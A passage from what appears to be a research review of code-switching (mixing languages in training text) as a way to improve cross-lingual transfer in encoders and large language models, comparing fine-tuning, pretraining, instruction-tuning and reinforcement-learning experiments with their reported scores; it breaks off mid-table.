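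The more important result comes from a control experiment on PAWS-X, where the model decides whether two similar sentences mean the same thing. mBERT averaged 81.6% on the six non-English languages, and SALT raised this to 84.1%. Replacing English words only with other English words gave 83.4%, so about 70% of the improvement required no foreign words. Wang, Huang and colleagues also list an earlier method that adds random noise to the word vectors during English training, which scored 84.1% as well.

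On this task, mixing seems to work largely by making the classifier less dependent on particular English words, which is consistent with Li and Murray's placeholder experiment on natural mixed text. On XNLI, however, foreign words themselves appear to contribute something. Swapping English words for English synonyms averaged 67.6% there, about two points below CoSDA-ML, according to figures that Wang, Huang and colleagues collected from earlier papers. Random noise brought almost no improvement on XNLI. The comparison is between separate studies, whose training details may differ.

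### Moving from easy mixes to hard ones

Replacing random words with translations can make a sentence incoherent. *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "All the services were great", which a program might turn into "todas les services waren great", with Spanish, French and German words. The paper proposes starting with lightly mixed sentences and gradually making the mix heavier, so that the word links learned early help the model interpret later sentences.

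Their method measures difficulty by how much the replaced words matter to the task. It starts from a model trained on English and traces each prediction back through the network. For a layer with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and outputs $z_j$, the relevance of an input is

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon}\, r_j,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each output passes its relevance back to the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. At the bottom of the network, adding up the absolute values over a word's vector gives the word's relevance score. In the example, "services" and "great" score highest.

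The temperature, $\tau$, sets the share of words to replace, and the program replaces the least relevant words first. At $\tau = 0.2$ it would change one of the five words, giving "All les services were great", and at $\tau = 0.6$ it would change three. Training begins with plain English, at $\tau = 0$, and $\tau$ rises by a fixed step, such as 0.1, each time the validation error stops falling.

A model trained this way tends to forget the earlier stages, so a scheduler keeps bringing them back. At stage $k$, it draws data from stage $i$ with probability

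$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\,i-k}}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} e^{\,m-k}}.$$

At the third stage, for instance, about 67% of the data is at the current level of mixing, 24% comes from the second stage and 9% from the first.

On PAWS-X, mBERT averaged 86.3% with progressive mixing and 84.8% with random mixing in the same set-up. The easy-to-hard order explains only part of this difference. When Li and colleagues reversed the order, starting with the heaviest mixes, the average was 85.7%, still 0.9 points above random mixing. Choosing words by relevance, or varying the amount of mixing, may account for much of the rest. Using one foreign language at a time lowered the average to 85.2%, consistent with Krishnan and colleagues' evidence that languages can help one another.

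Progressive mixing replaces the most relevant words last, whereas attention-informed training replaces only those words. The two are hard to compare because attention-informed training, the older method, used so few word pairs. On the Spanish and Thai dialogue data, attention-informed training averaged 78.6% for intent, compared with 85.8% for CoSDA-ML and 88.2% for progressive mixing.

Differences of half a point between these augmentation methods deserve little weight, because scores for plain mBERT, without any augmentation, vary by much more between training runs. Li and colleagues compare their PAWS-X results with a published plain mBERT score of 80.0%, but Wang, Huang and colleagues got 81.6% when they retrained it. Korean accuracy rose from 69.6% to 76.1% between the two runs.

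### Stronger encoders and weaker languages

Better pretraining reduced the need for augmentation. XLM-R is larger than mBERT and learned from about 2.5 terabytes of web text in 100 languages. Li and colleagues applied progressive mixing to both, with these averages for the non-English languages:

| Task | mBERT | mBERT with mixing | XLM-R | XLM-R with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 80.0 | 86.3 | 85.0 | 88.9 |
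| Document classification | 71.6 | 84.7 | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| Intent detection | 51.0 | 88.2 | 96.1 | 97.5 |
| Slot filling | 31.2 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 70.4 |

In document classification, mixing gained 13.1 points on mBERT but only 0.7 on XLM-R, and XLM-R without mixing beat mBERT with it. The main exception was slot filling in Thai, where XLM-R was still weak and mixing raised its F1 from 32.8 to 54.3. This suggests that mixing compensates for an encoder's weakness in other languages and helps less when the encoder is already strong in them. Large gains on mBERT are therefore a poor predictor of gains for a current model in a well-supported language.

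The weakest languages do not necessarily benefit most. Swahili was mBERT's worst language on XNLI and gained only 0.6 points from CoSDA-ML. XLM, which Qin and colleagues also tested, already scored 67.5% in Swahili and gained 2.5 points. If the dictionaries were the same for both encoders, dictionary quality alone cannot explain the difference. An encoder probably needs some knowledge of a language before individual translated words help, because the test sentences also contain grammar and many words that the dictionary lacks.

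A language's distance from English does not reliably predict the gain either. Krishnan and colleagues saw the largest improvements in languages whose structure differs most from English. But *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) found that code-switching during pretraining helped small English-Dutch models and not English-Chinese ones.

Dictionary coverage may also affect transfer. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *ChatZero*, measured it while building a dialogue generator from mBERT. Their English-Chinese dictionary covered 37.7% of the distinct words in one English training set, not counting very common words, while the dictionaries for five European languages covered 42.5% to 47.3%. Transfer was also weakest for Chinese, where the generator reached 88.4% of the performance of one trained on Chinese dialogues, compared with about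 91% to 93% for the other languages. But Chinese was also the language least similar to English by the researchers' measure, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of coverage from that of language similarity.

Some evidence suggests that high dictionary coverage is unnecessary. In *Boosting Zero-shot Cross-lingual Retrieval by Training on Artificially Code-Switched Data*, Litschko, Artemova and Plank (2023) trained a small encoder to rank search results. They replaced about 20% of the words in the training data using a word list from Wikipedia page titles, and about 45% using a fuller dictionary. Both improved the ranking by nearly the same amount when the query and documents were in different languages. Attention-informed training, which used twenty word pairs, also suggests that a small word list can be enough. It may be more important for the list to include the words that matter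 to the task than to cover much of the language's vocabulary.

### Tasks that depend on grammar

Dictionary replacement lowered average scores on two tasks that require a label for every word. Feng, Li and Koehn (2022), in *Toward the Limitation of Code-Switching in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned mBERT to identify parts of speech and to find names of people, places and organisations. They replaced 15% of the English words with translations in more than 30 languages. The average score for parts of speech fell from 74.73 to 74.59, and the average for names fell from 75.62 to 74.31. Part-of-speech scores fell further as the share of replaced words grew.

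The average for parts of speech conceals large differences. Arabic improved from 66.4 to 70.3, while Marathi fell from 70.5 to 65.4.

Feng and colleagues attribute the losses to the contexts in which the foreign words appear during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts the vector of a German noun to suit the English words around it, without regard to how the noun combines with other German words. At test time the noun appears among German words again, and the adjusted vector fits less well.

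Their remedy keeps the mixed sentence but changes how the encoder represents it. In the lower six layers, the vector at each position of the mixed sentence is replaced with a weighted average of the vectors of all the words in the original English sentence, with the most similar words weighted most heavily. At test time the encoder runs without this replacement. The method raised the average to 75.86 for parts of speech and 76.39 for names, slightly above plain mBERT on both.

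Code-switching does not hurt every word-level task, since CoSDA-ML produced some of its largest gains in slot filling. Recognising "Sunday" as a date depends mostly on the word's meaning, whereas telling a noun from a verb depends more on the word's ending and its neighbours, which dictionary replacement gets wrong. Plain mBERT also did badly at slot filling in Spanish and Thai, which left more room for improvement. Deciding whether a request is harmful is more like classifying documents than tagging parts of speech, so the losses Feng and colleagues found are probably not typical of safety classifiers.

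### Mixed training and monolingual tests

The search experiment shows most clearly that a gain can depend on the form of the test. Litschko and colleagues scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how near the top the first relevant document appeared. Dictionary mixing raised the average from 15.7 to 20.8 when the query and document were in different languages, such as an Arabic query and an Italian document, but barely changed it, from 25.5 to 25.8, when both were in the same non-English language. Encoders trained on translated data averaged 29.5 in that condition, so there was room for improvement. With the word list from Wikipedia titles, the average fell by a point, and the losses in Arabic and Italian were statistically significant.

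A ranker trained on English queries and English documents learns to rely on words that appear in both. Mixing languages in the training data removed about 31% of these exact matches, which forced the encoder to rely more on meaning. This helps when a query and a document share no vocabulary, but it has little benefit in searches within one language, where exact matches remain a good signal. The encoder also reads the query and document joined as a single text, so an Arabic query followed by an Italian document resembles the mixed-language training data more closely than a purely Arabic pair does.

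The gains extended to new languages. The encoder improved by 3.9 points across fourteen languages, eight of which had contributed no words to the training mixes, compared with 4.1 points across the other six alone. It became better at comparing texts across languages in general, but not at searching within each one.

Liu, Shi and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch by changing the training text. *ChatZero* uses ordinary mixes such as "Here is ein Beispiel", but also a version with only German words and blanks, "Hier ___ ein ___", so the model also trains on input without English. An additional training objective draws the vectors of the English, mixed and blanked versions together. In German, Chinese and French, the full system did better than one based on attention-informed mixing, but the two systems differ in several ways, so the blanks may not explain the improvement.

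Researchers still use variants of replacement. *Zero-Shot to Full-Resource* (2026) compares methods for analysing opinions in reviews. In one of them, a large language model replaces the key terms of each English sentence, and the training set also includes the sentence's full translation. In *A Two-Way Street*, Mazumder and Anil (2026) surveyed 1,451 papers on transfer between mixed-language and single-language text. They found that researchers seldom directly compare different amounts of switching or different choices of words to switch, and that few papers test how training on mixed data affects a model's ability in a single language.

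## Pretraining experiments that remove or add code-switched text

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned its languages, so the encoder experiments couldn't show whether code-switching matters while a model is learning them. Most of that learning happens in pretraining, when a model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across billions of words. The web pages in pretraining data contain some natural code-switching. Researchers can remove it, or add synthetic code-switched text, and compare the resulting models.

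The earliest experiments were on machine translation. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Alternating Language Modeling for Cross-Lingual Pre-Training*, replaced phrases with their translations and trained a model to predict words in both languages. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *CSP*, used no parallel text and instead extracted a dictionary from separate collections in each language. They replaced about half of each sentence and trained the model to restore the original words. On ordinary Chinese sentences translated into English, CSP scored 0.7 BLEU points higher than MASS, an earlier pretraining method. (BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one.) CSP led by 4.1 points on 200 Chinese sentences with English phrases from Google Translate mixed in. Its lead was largest, at 5.0 points, when the same sentences were mixed by its own replacement method and so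 most resembled its training text.

### Removing natural code-switching

Wang and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English web text and 600 million of Chinese, making Chinese the lower-resource language. They found Chinese in 0.4% of the English documents and English in about half of the Chinese ones. The English in the Chinese documents was mostly single words and names, such as "Microsoft". Whole English sentences made up about 3% of the mixed passages.

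To measure the effect of this mixing, they replaced every mixed document with an unmixed one from the same collection. They also trained a control model in case the new documents themselves affected the results. Its training text kept the mixed documents and used the same new documents to replace unmixed ones.

They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, perplexity is

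$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

so it rises when the model gives lower probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. They also measured accuracy on Chinese versions of two multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions.

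| Training text | Chinese perplexity | Average Chinese accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.2 | 36.9% |
| Control | 40.5 | 37.9% |
| No mixed documents | 66.0 | 32.8% |

The model trained without mixed documents gave the correct next token a probability about 39% lower on average than the control did. Guessing would score about 25% on the two tests. The control scored 12.9 points above that, and the model trained without mixed documents scored 7.8 points above it.

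The control rules out the new documents alone as the cause, but other explanations remain. Chinese pages without a single English word probably include fewer articles on science and technology, so the model may have lost useful content as well as code-switched text. Chinese Wikipedia also contains many foreign names in Latin letters, which a model that had never seen English inside Chinese text would predict badly. This would raise its perplexity even if it otherwise handled Chinese well. The problem affects the accuracy scores less, because the test questions are translations into Chinese.

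Wang and colleagues also trained models on text that contained only one form of natural mixing. Sentences followed by their translations lowered perplexity least in both English and Chinese documents. In Chinese documents, English sentences that replaced Chinese ones lowered it most, although they made up only about 2% of the mixed passages. These differences were too small to show up in accuracy.

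### Adding synthetic code-switching

The second half of the study used SynCS, in which a small model learns to write code-switched text from GPT-4o-mini's examples. Wang and colleagues first inserted English into the 600 million tokens of Chinese. With 300 million new English tokens, average accuracy on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy rose from 36.9% to 40.0%. Adding more English reduced the gain, because SynCS had by then altered over 60% of the Chinese sentences, leaving little ordinary Chinese. Putting English translations of words in brackets did the least damage, still raising accuracy by 2.4 points when every sentence was altered.

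Inserting Chinese into English documents worked much better. Only a fifth of the English documents were altered, so the model still had plenty of ordinary English. Accuracy rose by up to 10.1 points as the inserted Chinese grew to 2 billion tokens. Replacing English text with Chinese worked better than adding the Chinese in brackets.

They compared the best versions with a model that got 2,000 million extra tokens of ordinary Chinese web text, this time on twelve Chinese tests:

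| Addition to the training text | New Chinese tokens | Chinese perplexity | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.2 | 41.4% |
| Ordinary Chinese documents | 2,000 million | 29.0 | 43.0% |
| Chinese words in English documents | 100 million | 38.5 | 43.1% |
| Chinese words in English documents | 2,000 million | 35.0 | 44.9% |
| Chinese words and sentences in English documents | 2,000 million | 34.1 | 45.7% |

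The model answered Chinese questions as accurately with 100 million synthetic code-switched tokens as with 2,000 million ordinary ones. However, ordinary Chinese text made the model much better at predicting Chinese, as measured by perplexity, than any amount of synthetic mixing did.

On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, the best mixture scored 56.8%, compared with 45.0% for the model with extra Chinese. This one test accounts for over a third of the difference in the twelve-test average. The English training text came from educational web pages, which cover school science well, so mixing may have helped the model use in Chinese what it had learned in English. On C-Eval and CMMLU, two collections of Chinese exam questions, the best mixture did no better than extra Chinese, but both models scored around 30%, too close to guessing to support a firm conclusion.

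The twentyfold saving also leaves out the data behind the generator. SynCS relies on Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-4o-mini, which learned their Chinese from far more than 2,000 million tokens. A developer working on a language that no existing model writes well could not expect the same saving. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues added Chinese, Romanian and Bengali together, about 3,000 million tokens in all. Average accuracy on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy was as follows:

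| Language | No addition | Ordinary text | Synthetic mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 41.5% | 43.4% | 46.7% |
| Romanian | 32.4% | 33.8% | 36.6% |
| Bengali | 28.0% | 29.6% | 30.3% |

In Bengali, the lowest-resource of the three languages, mixing beat ordinary text by only 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so this difference may be due to chance.

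The gains in Chinese persisted after fine-tuning. When fine-tuned on English XNLI examples, the model pretrained on synthetic mixes scored 70.8% on the Chinese test, compared with 67.3% for the model pretrained on extra Chinese. Their English scores were almost identical. All these Chinese tests used only Chinese text, so the benefit extended to unmixed text. The study did not test the models on natural code-switching.

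### The BabyLM experiment

Rooryck and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with much tighter controls. They entered BabyLM, a competition that limits training text to 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. They divided their text equally among English, Dutch and Chinese.

The experiment compared models trained on two versions of the same documents. In the mixed version, a language model inserted foreign words into a third of the documents in each language and translated about half the sentences in another third. The remaining third was unchanged. The unmixed version kept every document in its original language. The two versions differed in length by only 2.9%, so both groups of models had about the same amount of text to learn from.

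Rooryck and colleagues trained 98-million-parameter models on each version in two ways. In the first, they shuffled all the documents and went through them ten times. In the second, they used a curriculum of ten passes through the documents with inserted words, then ten through those with translated sentences, then ten through the unmixed ones. For the unmixed version, the curriculum presented the same documents in the same order, without the foreign text. They ran each set-up with eight random seeds, which changed the model's starting parameters and the order of documents.

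Four control versions, all shuffled, separated possible causes of a benefit:

- inserted words only;
- translated sentences only;
- a full translation after each document in a third of the corpus, with some documents dropped to stay within the word limit;
- "word salad", in which a program put randomly chosen foreign words into a third of the documents.

The competition combines many language and reasoning tests into one score:

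| Training text | Shuffled | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 46.44 | 46.36 |
| Words and sentences mixed | 46.55 | 46.72 |
| Words only | 46.59 | not tested |
| Sentences only | 46.70 | not tested |
| Full translations added | 46.56 | not tested |
| Word salad | 46.08 | not tested |

The mixed curriculum beat the unmixed curriculum by 0.36 points, the only significant difference among the four main set-ups after correction for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.016$). But the unmixed curriculum was the weakest of the four, and a developer with unmixed text would normally shuffle it. The mixed curriculum's lead of 0.28 points over shuffled unmixed text was not significant ($p = 0.41$). The experiment doesn't establish a real benefit, though with eight seeds and such small effects, one could easily go undetected.

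It is also unclear whether the curriculum is necessary. Shuffled text with only sentences mixed scored 46.70, almost the same as the full curriculum.

Word salad, which used random foreign words, gave the lowest score of all in this experiment, although some earlier gains, such as those from Li and Murray's placeholders, seemed to come from disruption alone. Disruption may help a classifier during fine-tuning but apparently does not help a small model that is still learning its languages.

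Most of the mixed curriculum's lead over the unmixed one came from tasks with fine-tuning, such as topic classification, where it scored 74.3% against 72.3%. But nearly all these tasks used the same language for fine-tuning and testing, so the scores are weak evidence about zero-shot transfer. Mixed training also brought the models' vectors for English and Chinese sentences much closer together, but this large change in representation alignment produced only a small change in test scores.

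*Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* found that code-switched text helped English-Dutch models but made English-Chinese models perform worse than the unmixed baseline. Restricting where switches could occur seemed to reduce the harm slightly.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested whether dictionary replacement in English and Arabic text would help a model use knowledge from one language in the other. The heaviest setting altered 60% of the documents, giving each word in them a 50% chance of being replaced. No amount tested produced any knowledge sharing. The test was demanding because the documents used to measure transfer were left unmixed. It was also realistic, since a developer who mixes some pretraining text will still want the model to transfer what it learns from unmixed documents, including English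 safety examples.

### Continued pretraining with a curriculum

Developers seldom train a model from scratch to add one language. They usually take an existing model and continue its pretraining on text in that language. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs*, tested mixed text at this stage, mainly on Qwen 2, a model trained largely on English and Chinese. They wanted to improve its Korean, and their curriculum imitates a person learning a second language:

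1. The model trains on sentences that mix Korean and English words. GPT-4o wrote these from pairs of translated sentences. One begins "오늘 talk에서는 a different idea를", in which Korean endings attach to English words ("In today's talk, a different idea").
2. It trains on text that alternates between Korean and English sentences. Each sentence continues the text instead of translating the one before.
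3. It trains on ordinary Korean and ordinary English.

Each stage contained one billion tokens. The comparison model had continued pretraining on ordinary Korean and English only. The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2. K-MMLU consists of Korean exam questions, and CLIcK tests knowledge of Korean language and culture.

| Training | K-MMLU | CLIcK | English MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
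| Original model | 46.5% | 44.2% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary Korean and English | 49.8% | 55.1% | 66.7% |
| Curriculum | 54.1% | 64.6% | 67.0% |

The curriculum improved Korean performance much more than ordinary text did, while English performance fell by about the same amount with both. It also helped in other languages. On translated versions of MMLU, a smaller Qwen 2 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 4.2 points higher in Japanese and 7.9 points higher in Indonesian than it did with ordinary training.

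Most of the benefit came from the mixed text, and little came from the training order. Training the smaller model on ordinary Korean and English gave 29.0% accuracy on K-MMLU, while training it on word-level mixes alone gave 37.8%. Using all three kinds of text gave 38.5% in random order and 39.1% in curriculum order. Order mattered more for translation into Korean, where the score on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, rose from 61.2 to 63.8.

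The quality of the code-switched text made almost no difference. Yoo and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a one-billion-parameter model, and then with a program that swapped random Korean nouns for English ones from a dictionary. All three generators led to Korean MMLU scores of 49.3% or 49.4%. This is encouraging for developers with little money, but the noun-swapping program left the Korean grammar around each noun intact, and any faulty word was in English, which the model already knew well. Inserting faulty Korean words into English sentences might do more harm.

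Yoo and colleagues' test of the matrix language seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' findings. Mixes with Korean as the matrix language led to a Korean MMLU score of 49.4%, compared with 43.6% for mixes with English as the matrix language, whereas Wang and colleagues got better results by inserting Chinese into English than English into Chinese. The likely explanation is that the better method in both studies gave the model more text in the weaker language. Inserting English into the small supply of Chinese documents used up scarce Chinese text, while inserting Chinese into English documents added more. Yoo and colleagues wrote their mixes from translated sentence pairs, so using Korean as the matrix language didn't reduce their ordinary Korean text, and it produced longer stretches of Korean.

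The curriculum's advantage in Korean shrank as Yoo and colleagues increased the amount of ordinary text from one to eight billion tokens.

They also tested the smaller model on harmful prompts, although the curriculum contained no safety training. A language model scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, so the averages below are not the usual attack success rates.

| Harmful prompts | Ordinary Korean and English | Curriculum |
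|---|---|---|
| English | 26.3% | 27.0% |
| Korean | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| Korean-English mixes | 38.6% | 35.2% |

The clearest improvement was a fall of 3.4 points on mixed prompts. The changes in Korean and English were small and in opposite directions. Yoo and colleagues had adapted the GPT-4o instruction for their training mixes from the earlier study that created the mixed test prompts, so the training and test text came from closely related methods. The result is therefore weak evidence of safer behaviour on natural code-switching, and it shows almost no benefit for purely Korean requests.

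### The case for parallel text

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about code-switched text. Mazumder and Anil cite their study as the exception to a series of positive pretraining results.

Shao and colleagues trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of one other language (German, Spanish or French). They removed all documents they identified as bilingual, about 2% of the total, then restored some in separate training runs. About 14% of the bilingual documents were parallel, such as theses with abstracts in two languages. Another 72% were code-switched, such as forum discussions and articles with foreign quotations. The rest combined languages by accident, for example when an English page included a French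 software notice.

The following BLEU scores are averages of translation into and out of English, calculated from the scores they report for each direction:

| Language | All documents | No bilingual documents | Parallel restored | Code-switched restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20.4 | 9.8 | 19.2 | 9.8 |
| Spanish | 19.6 | 7.5 | 18.7 | 13.7 |
| French | 27.0 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 18.1 |

Parallel documents restored nearly all of the lost translation ability, although they were only about a fifth as numerous as code-switched ones. Code-switched documents recovered about half of the loss in Spanish and about a third in French. Shao and colleagues call their contribution minimal, which is accurate only for German. They also report an overall average of 12.4 for these models, but the models' six scores average 13.8.

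Part of the failure was that the model often wrote in the wrong language. When asked to translate from English into German, the model trained without bilingual documents produced German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on all the data. Most of the remaining outputs repeated the English. When it did write German, its BLEU score was 7.7, compared with 17.4 for the model trained on all the data.

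Other abilities changed much less. On a test that required reading a passage in one language and answering a question in another, removing bilingual documents lowered accuracy from 30.4% to 27.5%, and restoring the code-switched ones raised it to 29.5%. A similar test showed no loss. Scores on tests such as HellaSwag and XNLI mostly stayed within a point or two, with no consistent pattern.

### Whether definitions explain the disagreement

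Both studies remove "code-switching" from web text, but Rooryck and colleagues point out that the definition used by Shao and colleagues differs from their own. It also differs from that of Wang and colleagues:

| Text | Wang and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign name or term within a sentence | code-switching | usually too little to detect |
| Sentences followed by their translations | code-switching | parallel |
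| A foreign quotation without a translation | code-switching | code-switching |

The first row matters most. Shao and colleagues estimated the probability of each language for every sentence and averaged these over the document, giving longer sentences more weight. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the resulting shares of the two languages, they calculated

$$H = -P_1 \log P_1 - P_2 \log P_2$$

and looked further only at documents with $H$ above 0.1. With natural logarithms, a document reaches this value when the second language has a share of about 2%. One English name in a long German article would normally fall below it, so the article would stay in the "monolingual" training text. Wang and colleagues searched for English and Chinese characters, which made it easy to find even a single English word on a Chinese page. The word "Microsoft" could therefore make a Chinese document mixed but leave a German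 one monolingual.

This helps to explain why Wang and colleagues classed about half of their Chinese documents as mixed, while Shao and colleagues classed only 2% of their corpus as bilingual. Shao and colleagues did not remove scattered foreign words, which made up most of the mixing in the Chinese documents, so their results don't show that such words are useless.

The second row explains less. Wang and colleagues removed some text that Shao and colleagues would call parallel, but sentences with translations lowered perplexity less than any other form of mixing. Shao and colleagues likewise found that parallel text did little for tasks other than translation.

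The two studies also gave their models very different amounts of non-English text, so their definitions of code-switching cannot fully explain their different results. A model trained on 60 billion tokens of German can learn to answer German questions from German text alone, whereas one trained on 600 million tokens of Chinese depends much more on what it can carry over from English. The other experiments fit this explanation. Rooryck and colleagues defined code-switching much as Wang and colleagues did, but divided their text equally among three languages and found only a small benefit. The curriculum's advantage in Korean also shrank as ordinary text became more plentiful. The evidence is indirect, because these studies used different model sizes and training methods. Applying Wang and colleagues' stricter filter to a corpus with equal amounts of each language would separate the effect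 of scarcity from that of the definition.

Script may matter too. English, German, Spanish and French share an alphabet and many word pieces, which can link the languages even when no document mixes them. English and Chinese share far fewer word pieces.

Shao and colleagues also tested only natural code-switching, in which the text in one language is usually not a translation of the text in the other. Synthetic code-switching replaces words with their translations, so it contains some of the same information as parallel text. Their results therefore suggest that pretraining on natural mixed documents adds little translation ability, but they do not contradict the gains from SynCS. After fine-tuning on English-Chinese sentence pairs, the model pretrained on synthetic mixes scored 21.8 BLEU for translation into Chinese, compared with 18.4 for the one pretrained on extra Chinese text.

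## Instruction-tuning and reasoning experiments on large language models

Researchers who fine-tuned encoders could put foreign words only in the input. With generative models, developers can mix languages in any part of a training example: the prompt, the answer, and any reasoning the model writes before answering.

Fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict only the text it has to write, so a mixed-language prompt with an answer in one language gives it practice in understanding mixed text. Mixed reasoning teaches it to switch languages while working through a problem, for example by quoting a Korean question and doing the algebra in English. Mixed answers teach it to write mixed text for the user. Mohamed and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mixed answers, using over 14,000 requests to blend an English sentence with its Arabic, Chinese, French or German translation. They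 hoped that writing mixed text would help the model understand it. In an ordinary chatbot, mixed answers are usually a fault, and some developers use preference training to keep the output in the user's language.

Researchers have tested mixed-language prompts and reasoning mostly on reading comprehension, exam questions and mathematics. These tests measure capability rather than safety, since they don't check whether a model refuses harmful requests. Each test question is also in a single language, so the results are evidence about how models handle ordinary Korean or Swahili, not natural code-switching.

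### Several languages in one prompt

In *Beyond Bilingual Transfer*, Asano, Baek and Yamasaki (2026) combined up to four languages in each prompt during instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on requests paired with good responses. GPT-4o-mini generated about 200,000 English reading questions, each with a short passage and four options, and translated them into Japanese, Korean and Chinese. A program then rotated through the language versions, taking each sentence of the passage from the next version, then the question, then all four options together. The answer was only a letter.

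The comparison model was trained on the same number of examples, including translated ones, but each example was in a single language. Asano and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B three times on each version of the data and tested it on Belebele, which has 900 reading questions that human translators put into all four languages. The table shows average accuracy across the four languages, and its first two rows also average over the possible choices of training languages.

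| Training languages | Unmixed | Mixed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and one other | 74.9% | 76.3% | 1.3 |
| English and two others | 73.4% | 76.9% | 3.6 |
| All four | 73.5% | 78.1% | 4.6 |

Mixing more languages seems to bring a larger benefit, but the gap between mixed and unmixed models grows partly because the unmixed models did slightly worse when their training data covered more languages.

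The gain also probably doesn't reflect better transfer from English. With all four languages, mixing raised English accuracy by 4.9 points, at least as much as it raised accuracy in the others. English led the average of the other three by 8.7 points without mixing and 9.2 with it. Mixed training seems to have improved the model's reading comprehension in general, possibly because the options were often in a different language from the relevant sentence, so the model couldn't find the answer by matching words. Litschko and colleagues saw a similar effect when their search encoder could no longer rely on exact word matches.

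On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, mixing all four languages raised the average from 42.3% to 44.0%. The method helped another model, Qwen2-1.5B, much less. Its largest gain on Belebele was 0.8 points, and one combination of languages lowered its score by 0.1 points.

### Mixed questions for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. This suits mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, wanted to use it for medicine and cybersecurity, where English documents are plentiful but checkable questions in other languages are scarce. They made the questions as follows:

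1. A language model extracts an educational passage from an English document and chooses a phrase to hide. A program confirms that the phrase appears in the passage and replaces it with a blank.
2. The language model writes eight false alternatives, giving nine options in all.
3. A second model translates the passage and the options into the target language.
4. For some examples, the program pairs a passage in one language with options in the other. For others, the second model replaces phrases within the passage, putting Korean into English text or English into Korean text.

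The correct option is the same in every version, so one program can check the answers to all of them. The reward depends on the answer, not on the language of the reasoning.

Park and colleagues generated about 207,000 cybersecurity and 159,000 medical questions, then removed those that were too easy or led to short responses. This left between 44,000 and 50,000 for each of three models with about 3 billion parameters. All training versions also included general reasoning problems. The table shows average accuracy in the target language, and its cybersecurity results are for SmolLM3-3B.

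| Test | General problems only | English questions added | Translated questions added | Both, unmixed | Both, with mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Korean | 50.2 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| Cybersecurity, Hindi | 51.3 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Cybersecurity, Japanese | 59.2 | 59.9 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| Cybersecurity, Swahili | 40.6 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 41.3 | 42.8 |
| Medicine, Korean (Qwen2.5-3B) | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
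| Medicine, Korean (Llama-3.2-3B) | 22.7 | 26.6 | 26.3 | 27.8 | 28.3 |

Mixing gave the best average in every row. It beat the best unmixed training by 3.0 points for Korean cybersecurity and by 0.5 to 1.6 points elsewhere. For Swahili, the language with the fewest resources, it beat translated questions by only 0.8 points.

Park and colleagues repeated only the Korean cybersecurity experiment with several random seeds. Over three seeds, mixing averaged 61.5% and translated questions averaged 58.7%, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. But about four-fifths of the difference came from one of the three tests, SecEval, and the two methods tied at 80.0% on another. Mixing's leads of around a point in other languages are less certain.

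Mixing languages in the passage improved Korean accuracy more than putting the options in the other language. Training on unmixed questions in both languages gave 55.8%. Adding questions with options in the other language raised this to 56.3%, adding mixed passages instead raised it to 59.4%, and adding both raised it to 61.5%. Used alone, putting the options in another language helped less than training on translated questions.

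The translated questions still contained some English, because the translator left some technical terms untranslated. One "Korean-only" medical passage, for example, includes "epidermal growth factor receptor inhibitors". The experiment therefore compares heavy, deliberate mixing with light, incidental mixing, and may understate the effect of mixing compared with none.

### Mixed reasoning

In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer Korean questions by reasoning mainly in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the example reasoning, and a filter kept only text in which 5% to 20% of the characters were Korean. The researchers compared this mixed reasoning with reasoning entirely in English or entirely in Korean, using at least 50,000 examples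 for each type.

| Language of the reasoning | Mathematics, Gemma-3-4B | Korean culture, Gemma-3-4B | Mathematics, Kanana-1.5-8B | Korean culture, Kanana-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
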